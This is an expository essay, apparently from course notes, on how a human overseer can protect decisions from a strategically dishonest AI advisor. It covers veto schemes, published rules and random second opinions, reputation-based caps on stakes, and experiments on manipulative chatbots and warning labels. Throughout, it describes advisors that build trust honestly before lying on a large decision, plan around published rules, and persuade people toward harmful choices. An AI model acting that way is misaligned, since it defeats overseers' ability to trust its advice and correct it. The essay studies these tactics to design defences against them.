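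The overseer could instead give a veto to a colleague who learns only whether the proof passed and never reads the advisor's argument, so the advisor can't persuade the colleague directly. If the argument convinces the overseer, she may still plead with the colleague for the change, so the two shouldn't discuss it. The colleague also can't recognize a real emergency.

If the overseer publishes her rule, other people can see when she breaks it. Caps and standards of proof also work only if the advisor knows what to expect, and publishing the rule tells it. However, the advisor can then plan around the rule. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models a person who sometimes averages an advisor's number with a second opinion from a personal AI. The advisor can predict that opinion, and the person doesn't suspect the advisor of distorting its number.

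Suppose the advisor wants a decision of 10, the second opinion is 4, and the overseer averages the advisor's recommendation with the second opinion whenever she asks for one. If she always asks, the advisor recommends 16 and gets 10. If she asks at random two thirds of the time, the advisor does best to recommend 12. The decision is then 12 without the second opinion and 8 with it, so the advisor misses its target by 2 either way. An overseer who uses second opinions as protection should therefore publish how often she will ask for one, but not when.

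A compulsory delay before any exception takes effect removes the pressure to decide quickly and gives other people time to object. It fails in real emergencies, which may end before the delay does. The advisor can also use the extra days to argue its case, unless the overseer stops discussing the exception with it.

All these methods protect a bad rule as well as a good one, so an advisor that influences the writing of the rule may not need to break it. In APPROVAL, an advisor that persuades the overseer to set her standard of proof at 0.5 instead of 0.75 gets 60% of its proposals approved instead of 40%. She can reduce this risk by writing the first version of the rule before she consults the advisor, applying any revision only to later proposals, and leaving revisions to people who gain nothing from approvals. The advisor may still have shaped those people's ideas about which risks matter.

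### What a good record is worth

A long record of good advice gives the overseer another reason to relax her rule. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies advisors whose motives are uncertain. They become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, and in some situations they then benefit from exploiting their reputation. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes how an advisor whose interests oppose the overseer's sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

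For example, suppose honest advice gains the overseer a tenth of what is at stake in a decision, and a lie loses her all of it. A hostile advisor gains whatever she loses. She discovers any lie right after the decision and then stops using the advisor. If every decision has stakes of 1, the advisor has no reason to wait, so it lies immediately. But if it knows that 50 decisions with stakes of 1 will come before one with stakes of 100, it does better to be honest 50 times, which gains her 5, and then lie, which loses her 100.

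A hostile advisor would have given the same 50 honest answers, so an overseer who was 90% confident at the start that the advisor was honest should still be 90% confident when the large decision arrives.

She can limit her losses by capping the stakes that a good record unlocks. Let B be the most she is willing to lose overall, and let x₁ to xₙ be the stakes of the decisions on which the advisor has been honest so far. Its advice on them has gained her a tenth of their sum. She should follow it on the next decision only if the stakes are at most

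B + 0.1(x₁ + … + xₙ).

No matter when the advisor lies, the overseer loses at most her earlier gains plus B. If B is 1, this cap is 6 after 50 decisions with stakes of 1, so she would not follow the advisor on the decision with stakes of 100.

If every decision is as large as the cap allows, the cap grows by 10% with each honest answer and passes 100 after 49. A patient hostile advisor can therefore still make her lose all her gains, plus at most B. If she needs ten decisions to discover a lie, the stakes of all ten together must fit under the cap. The method also assumes that gains can make up for losses, which is false if the gains are useful bug fixes and the loss is an irreversible disaster.

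An advisor that simply wants approvals has more reason to stay honest, because it benefits from honest service too. As in the example of audits after training, suppose approval of an ordinary safe change is worth 1 to it, and the overseer stops using it once she discovers a lie. If there is also a 1% chance after each proposal that she stops for unrelated reasons, its future is worth 0.3 × 0.99/0.01 = 29.7. If she discovers a lie with probability d, it has no reason to lie about an unsafe change whose approval is worth k to it as long as

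k ≤ 29.7d.

If the overseer discovers half of all lies, she can trust the advisor with changes worth up to about 15 ordinary approvals. This cap doesn't depend on the length of the advisor's record. An advisor with 10,000 honest answers has just as much reason to lie about a change worth 20 approvals as an advisor with ten honest answers. The cap also has to fall as the advisor's last proposal approaches.

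Dividing a large decision into stages can bring each stage under the cap. The course notes also recommend moving in small steps, and use contracts for house builders as the example.

### Honest advisors have reputations to protect too

Morris shows that concern for reputation can also make a well-meaning advisor lie. An honest financial advisor may hesitate to recommend a risky investment, even a good one, because a dishonest advisor with surplus stock to sell would recommend it too.

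In Morris's model, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The overseer picks a number, and her loss is the squared distance between that number and the state. A good advisor shares her goal, while a bad one always wants a higher number. Suppose the advisor's information is right 90% of the time and the overseer thinks the advisor is equally likely to be good or bad. She expects a good advisor to report honestly and a bad one always to report 1.

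A report of 0 then convinces her that the advisor is good. A report of 1 lowers her trust from 50% to 47% if it turns out right, and to 9% if wrong. A good advisor that wants her to listen next time therefore has a reason to report 0 even when it believes the answer is 1. With these numbers, it gains by doing so if the next decision matters more than about 14 times as much as this one. Morris proves that if the advisor cares enough about its reputation, its reports convey no information.

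An AI system could learn a similar habit if overseers grew suspicious whenever it recommended approval. It might object to safe changes so that the overseers would take its later advice seriously.

Using the record still leads bad advisors to give less biased advice, because they want to protect their reputations, and it may help the overseer learn which kind of advisor she has. Morris finds that the damage to honest advice sometimes outweighs these benefits. When it does, she would do better to commit to ignoring the record.

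### Experiments with manipulative AI advisors

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested advisors much like Sobel's on students. The students answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, then received advice on five of them from a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. In an experiment with 420 students, the fifth question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. The table shows how many students adopted that answer.

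| Kind of advice | Feedback after each question? | Adopted the wrong answer after four right ones from the model | Adopted it after four wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| Recommended answer only | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| Recommended answer only | No | 19% | 16% |

After four right answers confirmed by feedback, the model talked two thirds of students out of an answer they had been 95% sure of on average. Without feedback, its record made no significant difference, so in that case a hostile advisor would not need to build trust by being honest first.

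In two earlier experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the last question was one the student felt unsure about. After giving four wrong answers, the model still persuaded 61% of students who had received feedback and 89% of those who hadn't. The instructions had warned students that the model might not always be correct. Those who received feedback noticed that it was often wrong, but they couldn't tell whether it was mistaken or deliberately misleading them.

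The results support giving a veto to someone who never sees the argument, since students who saw only a recommended answer were much less likely to accept a wrong one. The results don't show how much good advice such a person would also reject.

Telling people about an advisor's interests may not help much either. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, ran an experiment with 3,700 participants. Investors chose between two index funds, one of which was certain to pay them more. Without advice, 64% chose the better fund. A chatbot raised this share by 24 percentage points when instructed to promote the better fund, and lowered it by 29 points when instructed to promote the worse one. At these rates, access to the chatbot helps investors on average only if it promotes the better fund more than about 55% of the time.

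The chatbot was just as influential when investors knew it came from a bank with a financial interest in their choice, although they didn't know which fund the bank preferred. Human advisors on commission had less influence. When they promoted the worse fund, 49% of investors still chose the better one, compared with 35% of those advised by the bank's chatbot.

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 participants hypothetical choices about money or personal conflicts. In the personal scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42% of cases after talking to a manipulative agent with a hidden agenda, and in 13% after talking to a neutral one. In the financial scenarios, they switched in just over 60% of cases with the manipulative agent. The paper gives two different figures for the neutral agent in these scenarios,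 28% and 36%. Most participants still found the manipulative agents helpful.

Another version of the agent, with a list of established psychological tactics, did no more harm than the one with only a hidden agenda. It used urgency in 3% of its messages about money, so a delay meant to counter urgency would have addressed few of them.

Warnings have had mixed results. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw a flattering chatbot, but no label made them less susceptible to its advice. This may be because people readily believe a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them too.

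More specific warnings worked much better in an experiment reported in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026). The 488 participants asked for advice from an agent with a harmful hidden aim. For about half of them, the interface marked manipulative messages during the conversation, and they could open each marked message to see the tactic and the aim it served. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants' beliefs moved 15.3 points towards the agent's aim without the warnings and 3.3 points with them.

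However, these warnings used the agent's own plan for each message, which a real overseer would not have. When the researchers had a language model look for manipulation in the text alone, its labels hardly agreed with those of two human readers, who agreed only moderately with each other.

None of these studies had participants fix a rule in advance, so they provide no direct evidence of how well people keep one under this kind of pressure.

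### Could AI advisors become far more persuasive?

Some people who study AI risk expect powerful misaligned systems to be extremely persuasive, even if they have no irresistible arguments. They imagine a politician whose AI advisor has been right for months, including about a warning she regretted ignoring. It now tells her, falsely, that a trusted aide is undermining her. Staff memos and outside reports agree because their authors rely on the same AI. When she asks for the other side, it gives her the weakest counterarguments. She could refuse to trust such systems, but then she might fall behind rivals who trust them.

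Critics reply that politicians already depend on technical experts who have their own biases. These experts have influence without being extremely persuasive, and democracies have survived their advice. The critics think the real danger is deference to a very competent advisor, which they expect to become serious if decision-makers can no longer follow the issues even with help from opposing advisors. Defenders of the argument answer that human experts find it hard to influence many decision-makers at once, and that the people they advise still do most of the important thinking themselves.

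Hiding the advisor's arguments protects the overseer from persuasion, but an overseer who simply defers will still follow a bare recommendation. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, a model with a good record and feedback changed 25% of students' answers when it gave only a recommendation and 67% when it conversed with them. Persuasion seems to have mattered more than deference in this experiment, but the students could think the questions through for themselves. Deference would probably matter more where they couldn't.

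### Why people stop checking

Even an overseer who has not been persuaded may stop checking because it is slow. Audits look wasteful once they work, and competition adds to the pressure to skip them. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, models the choice between checking AI output and accepting it as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by not cooperating, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does.

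For example, suppose two companies rely on each other's AI-assisted work. Checking takes effort worth 3 from the company that does it and prevents errors that would lose each company 2. If both check, each gains 1, and if neither does, each gains 0. If only one checks, it loses 1 and the other gains 2. Each company does better by not checking, whatever the other does, so neither checks.

Hila expects this to spread through what he calls delegation lock-in, in which careful users start accepting AI output unchecked because checking puts them at a disadvantage against the majority who don't. Errors then build up while people lose the ability to spot them. The argument is theoretical, with no data on real users, and Hila also finds it plausible that a lasting minority would keep checking.

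He proposes that institutions change the payoffs through disclosure rules, audits, penalties and requirements to record where information came from. In the example, a penalty of more than 1 for skipping the check makes checking the better choice whatever the other company does. Someone must then verify that the companies checked, which is fairly easy when the check leaves a record, as running a proof checker does, but much harder when a manager says she read the advice carefully.
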